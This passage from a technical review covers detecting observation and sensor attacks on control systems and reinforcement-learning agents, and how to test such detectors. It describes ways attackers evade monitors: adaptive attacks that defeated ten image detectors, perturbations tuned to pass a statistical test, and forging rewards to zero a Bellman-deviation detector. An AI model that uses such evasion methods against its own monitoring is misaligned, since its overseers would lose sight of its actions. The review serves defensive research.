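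Researchers disagree somewhat about whether watermarks expose attackers who know or learn the system's dynamics. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro, in *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, find that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme catches only attackers who don't try to learn the system model. Weerakkody and colleagues cite work in which watermarks do expose attackers with this knowledge, but only when they use certain strategies. Both findings can be true, because a model helps an attacker get past a watermark only if the attacker also has the right access to commands or readings.

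*Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) is an early paper on private randomness, the general idea of using random values that only the defender knows. The random value can also be a property of the system. In *Authentication of cyber-physical systems under learning-based attacks*, Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues consider a plant with a random gain, which determines how strongly one state carries over to the next. The attacker knows the gain's distribution, but only the controller knows its value. In the tank example, an attacker who simulates the tank with a gain that is wrong by 0.1 leaves about 0.005 nats of evidence per reading.

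The attacker can reduce that error by eavesdropping, so Khojasteh and colleagues also consider a privacy-enhancing signal, which the controller adds to its commands to make learning harder. But random commands that an eavesdropper can read may make learning easier, because the eavesdropper sees how the system responds in more situations.

### Changing the system itself

If the attacker can read and alter every command and reading, the defender has to hide something else. Weerakkody and colleagues propose a moving target, which consists of extra components that respond to the real system according to rules that change at every step. A pseudo-random number generator produces the rules from a secret starting value, the seed. For example, the defender could attach a small weight to the cart that balances a pole, using a spring whose stiffness follows a secret schedule. An attacker who reports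 a false movement of the cart must also report how the weight would have moved, which depends on the spring's current stiffness.

Changing the rules frequently matters because an attacker can learn a fixed secret by eavesdropping. The defender knows the seed, so it can predict what the extra sensors should read. The attacker knows at best the distribution of the rules.

One simulation used four connected water tanks with four extra state variables and two extra sensors. The attacker added a constant voltage to the pumps and tried to subtract its effect from all readings. An attacker who knew the changing rules could alter the water levels considerably without leaving any evidence. One who drew rules at random from the correct distribution was easy to detect, even with the detector's false alarm probability set to one in ten million. Security therefore depends entirely on keeping the seed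 secret. The defender also has to build, maintain and accurately model the extra components.

Rani and Franceschetti list baiting as another defence against an attacker who knows the system. The defender deliberately changes the system in a way that the attacker's model doesn't include. For example, the defender could shift a pole's angle sensor by half a degree and subtract the shift in the controller. An attacker who simulates the original system would report angles centred on zero, which would be half a degree off after the controller's subtraction. An attacker who compares recent readings with the model can discover the change, so a bait works best against someone who relies on a manual or stolen design documents.

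### Sensors the attacker can't falsify

A defender can also protect the readings on their way to the controller. Ferrari and Teixeira (2020), in *A Switching Multiplicative Watermarking Scheme for Detection of Stealthy Cyber-Attacks*, pass the sensor outputs through a bank of filters before sending them over a possibly insecure network. The receiver knows the filters and can reverse their effect, so the scheme doesn't make the controller's commands noisier. If an attacker inserts readings without knowing the filters' current settings, the signal looks wrong after the reversal.

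Encrypting or coding a sensor's output protects only the connection. Weerakkody and colleagues point out that an attacker can heat a temperature sensor directly, and that neither method will reveal this.

An independent second sensor can reveal false readings if the attacker can't tamper with it, even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose a system is balancing a pole, and a second sensor measures the pole's angle with an error of 1 degree (one standard deviation). If the attacker reports that the pole is upright when it is leaning by 5 degrees, a single reading from the second sensor can detect most such attacks at a 1% false alarm rate. Detecting a constant discrepancy of 1 degree with 95% probability takes about 16 readings at the same false alarm rate.

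Unlike the other defences, a protected sensor works even if the attacker knows all about it, as long as they can't change its readings. Because it measures the real system, it also works against an attacker who can simulate that system perfectly. However, its calibration and maintenance must be protected too. In Langner's reconstruction, Stuxnet probably got past the separate pressure controllers by altering their sensors' calibration.

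### Checking observations against learned values

Rani and Franceschetti give the defender a different advantage, which is that their agent has learned how much reward to expect from each action in each state. The agent has no model of the system's dynamics. The attacker has learned such a model by eavesdropping and uses it to feed the agent false states. If the agent's estimates are accurate enough and the attacker's model is not, the false transitions will be worth noticeably more or less than the agent expects.

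The agent stores these expectations in a Q-function. Q*(x, u) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action u in state x and acts optimally afterwards, and V*(x) is its largest value over all actions. They satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(x, u) = E[r + γV*(x′)],

where r is the reward, x′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The agent has estimates Q̂ and V̂. After each step, it calculates

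d = Q̂(x, u) − r − γV̂(x′),

which is the temporal-difference error used in many learning algorithms, with the sign reversed. The Bellman deviation of a state-action pair is the average of d over all visits to that pair. A single d can be large by chance, but the average should be small if the reported transitions follow the real dynamics.

The detector works as follows:

1. Fix Q̂ after training, and choose ε̄, an upper limit on its largest error.
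2. At each step, add d to the total for the current state-action pair and count the visit.
3. Discard pairs with too few visits for a reliable average.
4. Divide each remaining total by its number of visits.
5. Raise an alarm if the largest average, ignoring its sign, exceeds (1 + γ)ε̄.

In clean operation, the agent's error in Q̂(x, u) contributes at most ε̄ to the long-run average, and its errors in V̂(x′) contribute at most γε̄. The threshold is the sum of these bounds, (1 + γ)ε̄, which is 0.19 when γ = 0.9 and ε̄ = 0.1.

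An attack adds a third term, the value drift. This is the average of r + γV*(x′) under the real dynamics minus its average under the attacker's model. The agent's errors can partly cancel the drift, by up to (1 + γ)ε̄, and the remainder still has to exceed the threshold. Rani and Franceschetti therefore guarantee detection without false alarms, with a probability approaching 1 over a long run, if

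Φ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄,

where Φ_min is the smallest drift, ignoring its sign, over all state-action pairs. They call this the information-advantage condition. In the example, the drift must exceed 0.38.

Suppose an action has a true probability of 80% of leading to a state worth 10, and otherwise leads to a state worth 5, where "worth" means r + γV*(x′). The average is 9. The table shows what happens if the attacker's model has a different probability.

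| Probability of the better state in the attacker's model | Value drift | Possible long-run average of d | Above 0.19? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | −0.19 to 0.19 | Never |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | Depends on the agent's errors |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.69 | Always |

The condition is stricter than necessary for many agents. It uses the smallest drift because the guarantee must hold for any policy, including one that visits only the pair where the attacker's model is best. But the alarm uses the largest average, so if an agent keeps visiting many pairs, a drift above 0.38 in just one of them is enough for detection.

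In the paper's simulated system, an agent moves along a line of 11 positions and stays at either end once it gets there. An attacker who has seen an action taken at an end position even once knows its outcome exactly. The drift for that position and action is therefore zero, and the condition fails even if the rest of the attacker's model is poor. The detector can still catch the attack at other positions.

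### Errors that don't affect value

Some false transitions leave no Bellman deviation. The reward in the same system depends only on the distance from the centre, so positions 2 and −2 have the same value. When the agent tries to stay at the centre, chance moves it 40% of the time, equally often left and right. If an attacker reports every such move as a move to the right, the value of the agent's reported position is still correct, so the drift is zero. A detector that counted transitions would gain 0.28 nats of evidence per attempt.

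Such an error may not be harmless, because the attacker controls the real plant separately. The drift measures how far the attacker's simulation changes the expected value, and it can be zero even when the attack is very damaging. A defender who can also learn a dynamics model should therefore check both.

The detector can also raise false alarms. A worn motor, for example, can change the real transitions enough to cause a large Bellman deviation without any attack. Rani and Franceschetti leave detecting such changes to future work.

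### Learning more than the attacker

An attacker who listens four times as long halves the drift. If the drift falls from 0.38 to 0.19, the agent has to halve its error, from 0.1 to 0.05, to keep up. That also takes four times as much experience, so the agent's learning time has to grow in proportion to the attacker's.

Rani and Franceschetti present this as a limit on any detection algorithm. But their proof uses the information-advantage condition, which they derived for their own detector, so it doesn't rule out another kind of detector that needs less learning.

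In their first simulation, the agent trained for five episodes of 1,000 steps and the attacker listened to one. The largest Bellman deviation stayed below the threshold without an attack and settled above it under attack. They then varied both learning times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. A straight line separated the combinations with high detection rates from those with low rates, as the theory predicts.

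The agent's one advantage over the attacker is that it can choose what to try during training, while the attacker can only watch. If the agent can explore unusual states and actions before the attacker starts observing, it will know their values when the attacker doesn't know their dynamics. It can later revisit some of them as a test. This reduces the agent's reward somewhat, and the agent has to make enough visits, because the detector discards rarely visited state-action pairs.

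### How long the averages take

The guarantee applies as the number of visits grows without limit, and the paper gives no rule for how many are enough. In the 80% example, chance gives d a standard deviation of 2, so reducing the uncertainty of its average to 0.05 takes 1,600 visits to that pair. Rani and Franceschetti allow reward noise with infinite variance, which is more general, but the averages may then converge much more slowly.

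The algorithm also needs a finite list of states. A pole's angle and speed vary continuously, so the pole almost never returns to exactly the same state, and the defender has nothing to average unless it groups similar states. Extending the algorithm to neural networks remains future work.

Attacks that start late take longer to find because the average includes all earlier clean visits, although Rani and Franceschetti prove that any finite delay leaves the long-run result unchanged. If the agent's values are exact and the drift is 0.5, then after 10,000 clean visits to a pair, it takes about 6,100 attacked visits to push the average above 0.19. A defender could instead run a CUSUM for each pair and each sign of d, subtracting slightly more than 0.19 at every visit. A long clean period would then not delay the alarm.

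If the attacker is active only a fraction ν of the time, the condition becomes νΦ_min > 2(1 + γ)ε̄. In the example, attacking a quarter of the time therefore raises the required drift from 0.38 to 1.52. The proof assumes that ν is the same for every state-action pair. An attacker who interferes only in certain states breaks that assumption, but also concentrates the evidence in those states, which may make it easier to detect.

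### Relying on honest rewards

In this model, the attacker falsifies only the states, and the rewards follow from the reported transitions. An attacker who could also set the rewards and knew Q̂ could make every d exactly zero, whatever states it reported, by reporting r = Q̂(x, u) − γV̂(x′) at every step.

Even with honest rewards, the defender should keep Q̂ secret. An attacker who knows Q̂ could adjust the reported transitions until their average value matches it, for instance by offsetting too many bad outcomes with a few very good ones. The published analysis doesn't cover this case because it assumes the attacker follows a fixed model of the dynamics.

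A reward measured on the real plant, where the attacker cannot alter it, would work like a protected sensor and be more useful than the model assumes. Even if the attacker's simulation were perfect, a drop in the plant's output would give the agent less reward than the reported states should produce, and the Bellman deviation would rise.

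## Testing a detector

A test can make a detector look much better than it is, for example by reusing clean episodes or by trying only attackers who don't know the detector exists. A defender can avoid the most common mistakes by taking the steps below in order.

### Count false alarms on fresh clean episodes

The defender runs the complete detector, at its final threshold, on clean episodes that weren't used to train its models or choose the threshold. Defenders can't reuse the calibration episodes, because they chose the threshold to give an acceptable false alarm rate on those episodes.

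If a detector's true false alarm rate were 1%, it would get through 300 clean episodes without a false alarm only 4.9% of the time, so 300 clean episodes without one support a claim that the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. If there is one false alarm, the same claim requires about 470 episodes. With only 20 episodes and no false alarms, the defender can claim only that the rate is below 14%. A system that runs continuously must go without a false alarm for about three times the claimed average time between them. For example, the robot arm from earlier sections would have to run for three days without a false alarm to support a claim of at most one false alarm a day.

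The published pseudocode for DEXTER, the detector based on window statistics, contains an error that such a test could reveal. Nasvytis and colleagues add up DEXTER's scores with CUSUM and choose a threshold that 1% of clean episodes should exceed. In the pseudocode, the sum resets at zero during operation but not during calibration. Because resetting can only raise the sum, the calibrated threshold is too low. If the real code does the same, the false alarm rate over long episodes with independent scores would be about 2% instead of 1%.

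This CUSUM also has no slack, so even without an attack, its sum tends to move further from zero in longer episodes. A threshold that gives a 1% false-alarm rate at one episode length would give a rate of about 32% for episodes four times as long. Test episodes should therefore last as long as those in operation.

A high false alarm rate also makes other results hard to interpret. Danesh and Fern report average detection delays of about five to seven steps, with alarms on 9% to 18% of clean steps, depending on the task. If alarms on 12% of clean steps were spread out at random, one would come about every eight steps even without a fault. Some of the quick detections may therefore be false alarms that happened to follow a fault. Danesh and Fern consider their false alarm rates too high for practical use and call for reducing them by orders of magnitude.

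### Report AUROC, missed episodes and delay separately

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be slow to raise an alarm, or never raise one.

In one test by Nasvytis and colleagues, a severe force disturbed Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The dynamics-model error had an AUROC of 0.98, but its CUSUM alarm took 200.8 steps on average, about the length of an episode, so it hardly ever went off before the episode ended. DEXTER had an AUROC of only 0.69, but its alarm went off after 55 steps. However, DEXTER's alarm took between 44 and 66 steps in nine of the ten tests on this arm, whether the disturbance was minor or severe. False alarms could produce the same pattern, and the results tables don't include a measured false alarm rate, which would show whether they did.

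*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag et al., July 2026) reports ranking and delay separately for eight detectors. In its tests, one trained agent controls LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight sensor values and four possible actions. The researchers fitted the detectors to 30 clean runs of up to 500 steps, then tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 runs for each. Every fault began at step 166.

The table shows averages over the nine faults. The third column gives the share of clean steps that a detector flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of faulty ones. A detector that guessed at random would flag about 95% of clean steps too.

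| Detector | AUROC | Clean steps flagged | Delay of the alarm (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics-model error | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement between prediction models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
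| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The dynamics-model error has the highest AUROC but the slowest alarm. Mittag and colleagues explain that its alarm threshold is the highest score on held-out clean data, and many faulty steps stay below it even though they score higher than clean steps at the same moment. If the scores were Gaussian, an AUROC of 0.874 would mean that faults shift the scores up by 1.6 standard deviations. With a threshold that one clean step in 100,000 exceeds, the detector would then flag only about one in 245 faulty steps.

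The delays aren't strictly comparable, because most of the other detectors use a high percentile of the clean scores as their threshold, which allows more false alarms. In one of the hardest tests, where the spacecraft's dynamics changed only when the agent fired the main engine, CUSUM raised alarms fastest, after 146 steps. But its AUROC there was 0.470, slightly worse than chance, so the fault probably didn't trigger its alarms.

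The benchmark records a run without an alarm as a delay of 334 steps, the time left after the fault begins. An average delay of 200 steps could therefore mean that every alarm took 200 steps, or that 40% of runs had an immediate alarm and the other 60% had none. Because this difference matters to a defender, reporting the share of missed attacks separately from the delays for detected ones is clearer, as is counting any alarm before the attack begins as a false alarm.

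### Compare steps from the same moment of an episode

Many tests start a fault partway through an episode and compare the detector's scores before and after it. But scores can also change without a fault, because the system may behave differently as the episode goes on. For example, a spacecraft close to the ground moves differently from one that has just begun its descent.

An extreme case is a "detector" whose score is the number of the current time step. Every step after the fault begins has a higher number than every step before it, so this score has an AUROC of 1 within each episode, even though it ignores the sensors. Danesh and Fern calculate AUROC within each episode and then average the results, so this detector would also score 1 on their measure. Starting the fault at a random time, as they do, doesn't prevent this.

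Mittag and colleagues instead compare each faulty step with the same time step of a clean run with the same random seed. On this comparison, the step counter has an AUROC of 0.5. The Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly trajectories that start close together move apart, scored 0.901 on the usual comparison but only 0.539 on the matched one. The AUROC of the dynamics-model error fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

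They also labelled clean runs as if a fault had begun at step 166. The Lyapunov detector had an AUROC of 0.812 on these runs, so most of its apparent success came from the timing. The kernel density score had an AUROC of 0.376, so its clean scores tended to fall over time. For a detector like this, the usual comparison can hide an ability to detect faults.

Matching clean and faulty flights by time works less well when the fault changes the flight. The clean spacecraft may have landed while the faulty one is still in the air, so part of the difference in their scores comes from being at different stages of the flight. The steps soon after an attack starts are the most informative for a defender who wants to detect it before it has had much effect.

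### Run attacks in the live loop

A recorded run can't show how the agent reacts to false observations. Mittag and colleagues tested the five observation faults by altering recordings and the other four in live runs. The table gives the best detector for each fault and how long its alarm was delayed.

| Fault | Test | Best detector | AUROC | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sensor noise | Recorded | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
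| Sensors drop to zero | Recorded | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Sensor values shuffled over time | Recorded | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift in the readings | Recorded | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | Recorded | Dynamics-model error | 0.697 | 323 |
| Stuck motor | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Changed dynamics | Live | Dynamics-model error | 0.927 | 297 |
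| Dynamics change for one action only | Live | Dynamics-model error | 0.636 | 334 |
| Dynamics change gradually | Live | Dynamics-model error | 0.869 | 326 |

The stuck motor shows why a live test matters. Kernel density is based on where the spacecraft is, not on what the motor does, but the fault soon pushed the craft into unusual states that the detector could flag. Mittag and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the detector can identify a motor fault. An observation attack could also become detectable by pushing the system into unusual states, and a test on recordings would miss this.

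Mittag and colleagues expected CUSUM to do well on gradual changes, since it is designed for lasting shifts, but report that it didn't. Its AUROC was 0.495, no better than chance. This is weak evidence about CUSUM as a rule for raising alarms, because the result depends on which statistic the benchmark feeds into the sum and how much slack it subtracts. A running sum also carries over values from earlier steps, so it is a poor score for judging single steps.

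In the older benchmark, Danesh and Fern corrupted the readings before the policy received them, so the data include the agent's reaction to the sensor faults. They altered at most 20% of the sensors and avoided faults that made the agent crash almost immediately, because a crash is trivial to detect. On CartPole, these faults lowered the average return from 500 to between 424 and 448. A detector that detects only crashes can have a high detection rate against a violent attack, so a test should report the damage alongside the detection rate.

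Live tests can also reveal the attack through information that the detector shouldn't have. Running the perfect illusory attack can check for this, because no detector can distinguish it from clean operation by the trajectory alone. If the detector flags these episodes more or less often than clean ones, by more than chance would explain, there is an error in the test or in the attack. For example, attacked CartPole episodes may end early and so contain fewer steps on which a false alarm could occur. Clean and attacked episodes should therefore have the same length.

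### Attack with knowledge of the detector

Unlike a fault, an attacker can adapt to the detector, by looking for the smallest change that still does harm and choosing the kind of change that the detector handles worst. The average over the nine faults is therefore a poor guide to security. When Mittag and colleagues multiplied the spacecraft's movements by 2.2, the dynamics-model error had an AUROC of 0.927, but with a factor of 1.15 the AUROC was only 0.608. None of the eight detectors reliably caught delayed observations, an attack that requires access only to the sensor channel.

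Research on image classifiers shows how much a detector's results can depend on what the attacker knows. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten published detectors against three attackers. The first doesn't know the detector exists. The second knows everything about it, including its parameters. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but can't access it, so this attacker trains a substitute and hopes that images that fool the substitute also fool the original.

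Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their developers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. An attacker with full knowledge of the detectors defeated all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector was a separate neural network trained to recognise adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it was right 98% of the time when the attacker ignored it. To attack it, Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single classifier that has an extra label for "attack". If F(x)ⱼ is the classifier's score for label j, and the detector's output D(x) is positive when it would flag the image x, the score for the extra label is

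(D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ F(x)ⱼ.

When the highest ordinary score is positive, the combined classifier chooses the extra label exactly when D(x) is positive. So if it gives an image the attacker's chosen label, that image also passes the detector. This attack succeeded every time, and the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

The search follows the gradient of this score, and it works badly if the score varies by several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious choice of score often made a detector seem much more robust than it was, so an attack may fail only because the search was poor.

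### Re-testing published detectors

More recent studies of image detectors usually include an attacker who knows the detector, because such attackers can often bypass detectors that look reliable in ordinary tests (*GraphRectify*, 2026). These studies offer several lessons for testing an agent's detector.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) separately measures how often an attack fools the classifier, how often a successful attack evades the detector, and how often both happen. If an attack fools the classifier on 80% of images and evades the detector on a quarter of those, it fully succeeds on 20%. For an agent, the equivalent is the share of episodes in which the attacker does serious harm before any alarm. The study also uses smooth approximations in place of detector steps that would block the attacker's gradients, so that the attack doesn't fail merely because it can't calculate how to change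 the image.

*Learning to Verify* (2026) sets the detectors' thresholds to reject 5% of clean images, then attacks the classifier and detector together. The paper's new detector did better than the older ones, but it had been trained on the main attack method. Its performance varied more between sets of images against a method that measures the size of the change to the image differently. A defender should always hold back at least one kind of attack from training and use it for testing.

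*SpaNN* (2025) tests detectors of adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that mislead a camera system. It tries seven settings, from 0 to 0.95, of a parameter γ that controls how strongly the attacker favours evasion. One older detector was unaffected at most settings but missed far more patches at 0.95. A test that stopped at 0.5, the next lower setting, would have missed this weakness. The attacks targeted the paper's new detector, so they don't show how the older ones would perform against attacks aimed at them.

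An attacker against an agent has to plan a sequence of perturbations, so following gradients through a single image isn't enough. A defender can train the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the agent's losses and penalising it for raising the detector's score. The attacker should observe everything the threat model allows, including the current CUSUM value if it can calculate it. The defender repeats the training with several penalty sizes and random seeds. If the strongest attack found gets weaker when the perturbation budget grows, the training has failed to find the best attack, because the attacker doesn't have to use the extra budget.

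### An attack tuned to pass a statistical test

In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) adjusted an attack until it passed a statistical test on the observations. Their simulation uses recorded data on weather and household electricity, and its agent charges and discharges a home battery to reduce the power drawn from the grid. The attacker alters the agent's readings so that the agent discharges the battery when it should charge it, or the reverse.

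The test, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), checks whether two sets of observations could come from the same distribution. The researchers shrank the perturbations to at most 3% of a reading's range, and allowed much smaller changes, or none, to some readings. The attack then passed the test and still raised electricity use by nearly 10%. Against a different agent, which chose from a fixed list of charging levels, attacks that passed the test raised electricity use by only 3%.

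The same test detected the attack when the researchers applied it to the absolute change from one observation to the next. Each false reading was close to the true one, but the attacker chose the errors separately at every step, so the readings changed more between steps. This supports monitoring changes as well as values, but it doesn't show that the second test is secure, because the attacker didn't include these changes in the attack's objective. An attacker who included them might pass both tests, though probably while doing less damage.

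Broda-Milian and colleagues point out that their test compared the false observations with the true ones from the same period. A real defender has only older data, which is a disadvantage because the weather and people's habits change. Even clean data failed the test when the researchers compared consecutive months, or even-numbered hours with odd-numbered ones. They had to divide the hours of each day at random to get two matching sets.

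However, this comparison also makes it easier for the attack to pass. Two random halves of the clean data differ by chance, whereas the attacked data are the clean data plus small errors, so they share the same chance variation. It is therefore unsurprising that the attack's discrepancy was lower than all 100 values from clean data. Exposing the attack also took a whole episode (a year of hourly readings). About 98% of the changes between observations lay within the normal range, so the attack would be hard to detect from a few hours of data.

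### Training an attacker and a detector against each other

A detector trained against one attack may only teach the attacker to switch to another. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, train both sides repeatedly. Their attacker exaggerates the travel times that a navigation app receives, so that drivers take slower routes. The detector sees the reported travel times for all roads over the last few steps. An alarm stops the attack, and the defender tries to minimise

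total travel time + C × number of false alarms,

where C is the cost of one false alarm. The training works as follows:

1. Start with no attack and no detector.
2. Train a new attacker against the defender's current mix of detectors.
3. Train a new detector against the attacker's current mix of attacks.
4. Add both to the collection, and calculate an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing how often it uses each policy.
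5. Repeat until new policies bring no improvement.

The defender picks a detector at random according to the equilibrium. The attacker may know the probabilities, but not which detector is running.

The resulting defence did 14% better than the best alternative on a map of Sioux Falls with 76 road segments, and 4% and 34% better on two artificial road networks. It also remained effective against two older attacks that were not used in its training. It is less clear how much of the attack's damage the defence prevents. According to the results, it limits the increase in travel time "by" 24% to 38%, but according to the conclusion, it limits the increase "to" 34%. The conclusion also claims a 22% advantage over earlier methods, but that figure matches the attacker's advantage on the Sioux Falls map, not the defender's.

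The method's guarantee holds only if each side finds its best response in every round. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the final detector is robust only to attacks that the training could discover. The significance tests use 64 episodes per policy, with the number of vehicles varying by just 0.05%, so they show little about how results would differ between training runs or on days with unusual traffic. After the last round, a defender should freeze the detector and train a new attacker against it from scratch, for longer than in any earlier round.

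### Plot the attacker's impact against the time between false alarms

The last step is to measure how much harm the best attack can do at each threshold. The defender plots this harm against the average time between false alarms, as Urbina and colleagues did for the water treatment plant. The defender must retrain or recalculate the attack for every threshold, because an attack designed for a strict threshold leaves unused much of the room a looser one allows.

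How detectors compare can depend on what kind of error causes the harm. Suppose the score is Gaussian when there is no attack, and the attacker can replace it with any value, as in the zero-alarm attacks described earlier. The table gives the largest errors, in standard deviations, that never trigger an alarm. The CUSUM has a design shift of 0.5. The brief error lasts one step and starts when the CUSUM's sum is zero.

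| Steps between false alarms | Single-step threshold, brief or lasting error | CUSUM, lasting error | CUSUM, brief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3 | 0.25 | 4.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.25 | 23 |

CUSUM is much better when only lasting errors do harm, as in a tank that slowly overfills, and making false alarms rarer then has no downside. The single-step threshold is better when one wrong reading can do harm. The vertical axis should therefore show damage to the real system, such as litres spilled or the share of episodes in which the pole falls, rather than the size of the false readings.

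In the vehicle-routing game, the penalty C for a false alarm serves as the threshold. A detector trained with a higher C raises fewer alarms. Training detectors with several values of C and measuring each one's false alarms would produce the same kind of plot.

### Whether surviving known attacks shows that a detector is safe

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that watches the series of images someone submits to a classifier, to catch an attacker searching for an adversarial example. An existing adaptive attack could evade it only by adding a lot of noise to the image. The researchers argue that any other attack would need similarly excessive changes because the detection criteria are so strict, a kind of argument that is common in papers on detection.

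One attack's failure is weak evidence that a detector will catch all attacks. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors that had passed their developers' own tests, in some cases by changing only the objective used to search for adversarial inputs. If an attack fails in all 300 test episodes, it probably succeeds less than 1% of the time, but the defender still doesn't know how often a different attack would succeed.

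A detector that survives a serious attempt to evade it still makes an attacker who relies on published methods work harder, and the result can show that one detector is harder to beat than another. How much the result means depends on the effort put into the attempt. An attacker trained for a few hours on one random seed is a weak test if a real opponent could spend months.

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, but only within its assumptions. For a linear system with known noise, a defender can calculate the largest error that any attacker could sustain without raising an alarm. That calculation does not cover an attacker who can also alter the log, or a plant that behaves differently from the model. If the threat model gives the attacker everything needed for a perfect illusory attack, a detector that reads only the trajectory is unsafe, however well it performs in tests.

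A defender can report the most harmful attack found so far, along with the threat model and the effort spent searching. For example, they might report that the best of 50 trained attackers tipped the pole before an alarm in 8% of episodes, at a false alarm rate of one per 10,000 steps. A better attack can only raise the 8%, so the defender should repeat the search when researchers publish a new method or when the policy changes.

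## Acting on an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the response to it works. The right response depends on how often false alarms occur, how quickly an attack does damage, and which sensors and controls the defender can still trust.

### Five responses

| Response | Cost after a false alarm | How long it stays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the reading with a prediction | Slightly worse control | Until the prediction drifts too far, about 70 steps for the pole |
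| Clean the reading | Very little | As long as the altered reading still depends on the true state |
| Switch to a cautious controller | Slower work | As long as some action is safe in every state the system might be in |
| Call a person | The person's time, and some trust in later alarms | Not at all until the person acts |
| Stop | Lost output, and any harm from stopping | Indefinitely, if the system is safe at rest and the command gets through |

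*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024), a survey, describes how a system replaces sensor readings with predictions. The system stores recent readings and commands in a sliding window. After an alarm, it takes an earlier state, uses a model to estimate the state that later commands should have produced, and gives the controller that estimate instead of the sensor reading.

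The estimate gets worse over time. If the starting state has the pole's lean wrong by 0.1 degrees in the standard CartPole benchmark, the error soon doubles every nine steps. After about 70 steps (1.4 seconds), it reaches 12 degrees, the lean at which the episode ends. The controller keeps the predicted pole upright while the real one falls. Making the starting state ten times as accurate adds only about 30 steps.

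The prediction has to start from a state before the attack began, so the detection delay uses up part of this time. The CUSUM designed to detect a shift of 0.5 standard deviations took 49 steps on average to do so, which would leave about 20 steps. In a stable system, such as a heated room, the starting error fades, so a prediction can remain useful for much longer.

Repeating the last reading can fail sooner. *A Formal Approach to Physics-Based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) models an attacker who chooses when to freeze a temperature sensor's reading. The system stayed safe for four time slots but had a 10% chance of becoming unsafe by the fifth.

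Drift can also prevent the system from recovering after the attack. If the detector compares new readings with a prediction that has drifted, correct readings look false, and the system may keep rejecting them. A defender should therefore limit how long the system runs on predictions, then switch to another response.

A cautious controller doesn't need to know the exact state if one action is safe in every possible state. If one sensor puts an obstacle two metres ahead and another puts it five metres ahead, braking as if it were two metres away is safe either way. But if one sensor reports that a pole leans left and another that it leans right, no push is safe in both cases.

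According to *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025), no method can recover the state once the attacker controls half or more of the sensors. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) works out which states remain possible in a linear system. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) calculates safe actions directly from past readings and commands, which is faster than reconstructing the state but makes the actions more conservative than necessary.

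A fallback controller that reads the same sensors as the main one can be just as easy to deceive, even if it was trained for safety. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attack on controllers trained for safety. The attacker needs only the live observations and recordings of the task done safely, and has no access to the controller's network.

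Calling a person helps most if that person has information the detector lacks. The volunteers in the study by Franzmeyer and colleagues flagged clean and illusory videos about equally often, so an operator who sees only the same observations may add little. Someone who looks at the pole directly can check whether the observations are true, but not within two seconds, so the system needs another response while it waits.

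Stopping works for a robot arm that can hold its position, but not for a drone in flight. The stop command also has to reach the machine. In Stuxnet's pressure attack, a command from the control program would not have reached it.

### Restoring altered observations

*Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that cleans observations after an alarm. The system leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds two neural networks, both recurrent variational autoencoders. Unlike the autoencoders described earlier, these read a sequence of observations and compress it into a partly random code.

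The first network, the detector, learns to reproduce clean observations. It raises an alarm if any number in the observation differs from its reconstruction by more than a threshold. After an alarm, the second network, the denoiser, estimates the true observation, and the policy acts on that estimate. Otherwise, the policy receives the original observation.

To train the denoiser, Xiong and colleagues needed pairs of altered and true observations. Collecting them by attacking a running robot could make it fall, so they recorded clean runs and altered the recordings afterwards. They tested the defence against four attacks:

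- The opposite attack looks for the perturbation that changes the policy's action the most.
- The Q-function attack looks for the perturbation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value.
- The optimal attack uses a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, to choose perturbations that minimise the reward.
- The enchanting attack plans a harmful series of actions, then alters the observations so that the agent takes them.

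Only the first two attackers can work on recordings, so the denoiser's training did not include the other two. All four attackers interfered only when the agent's expected future reward was low.

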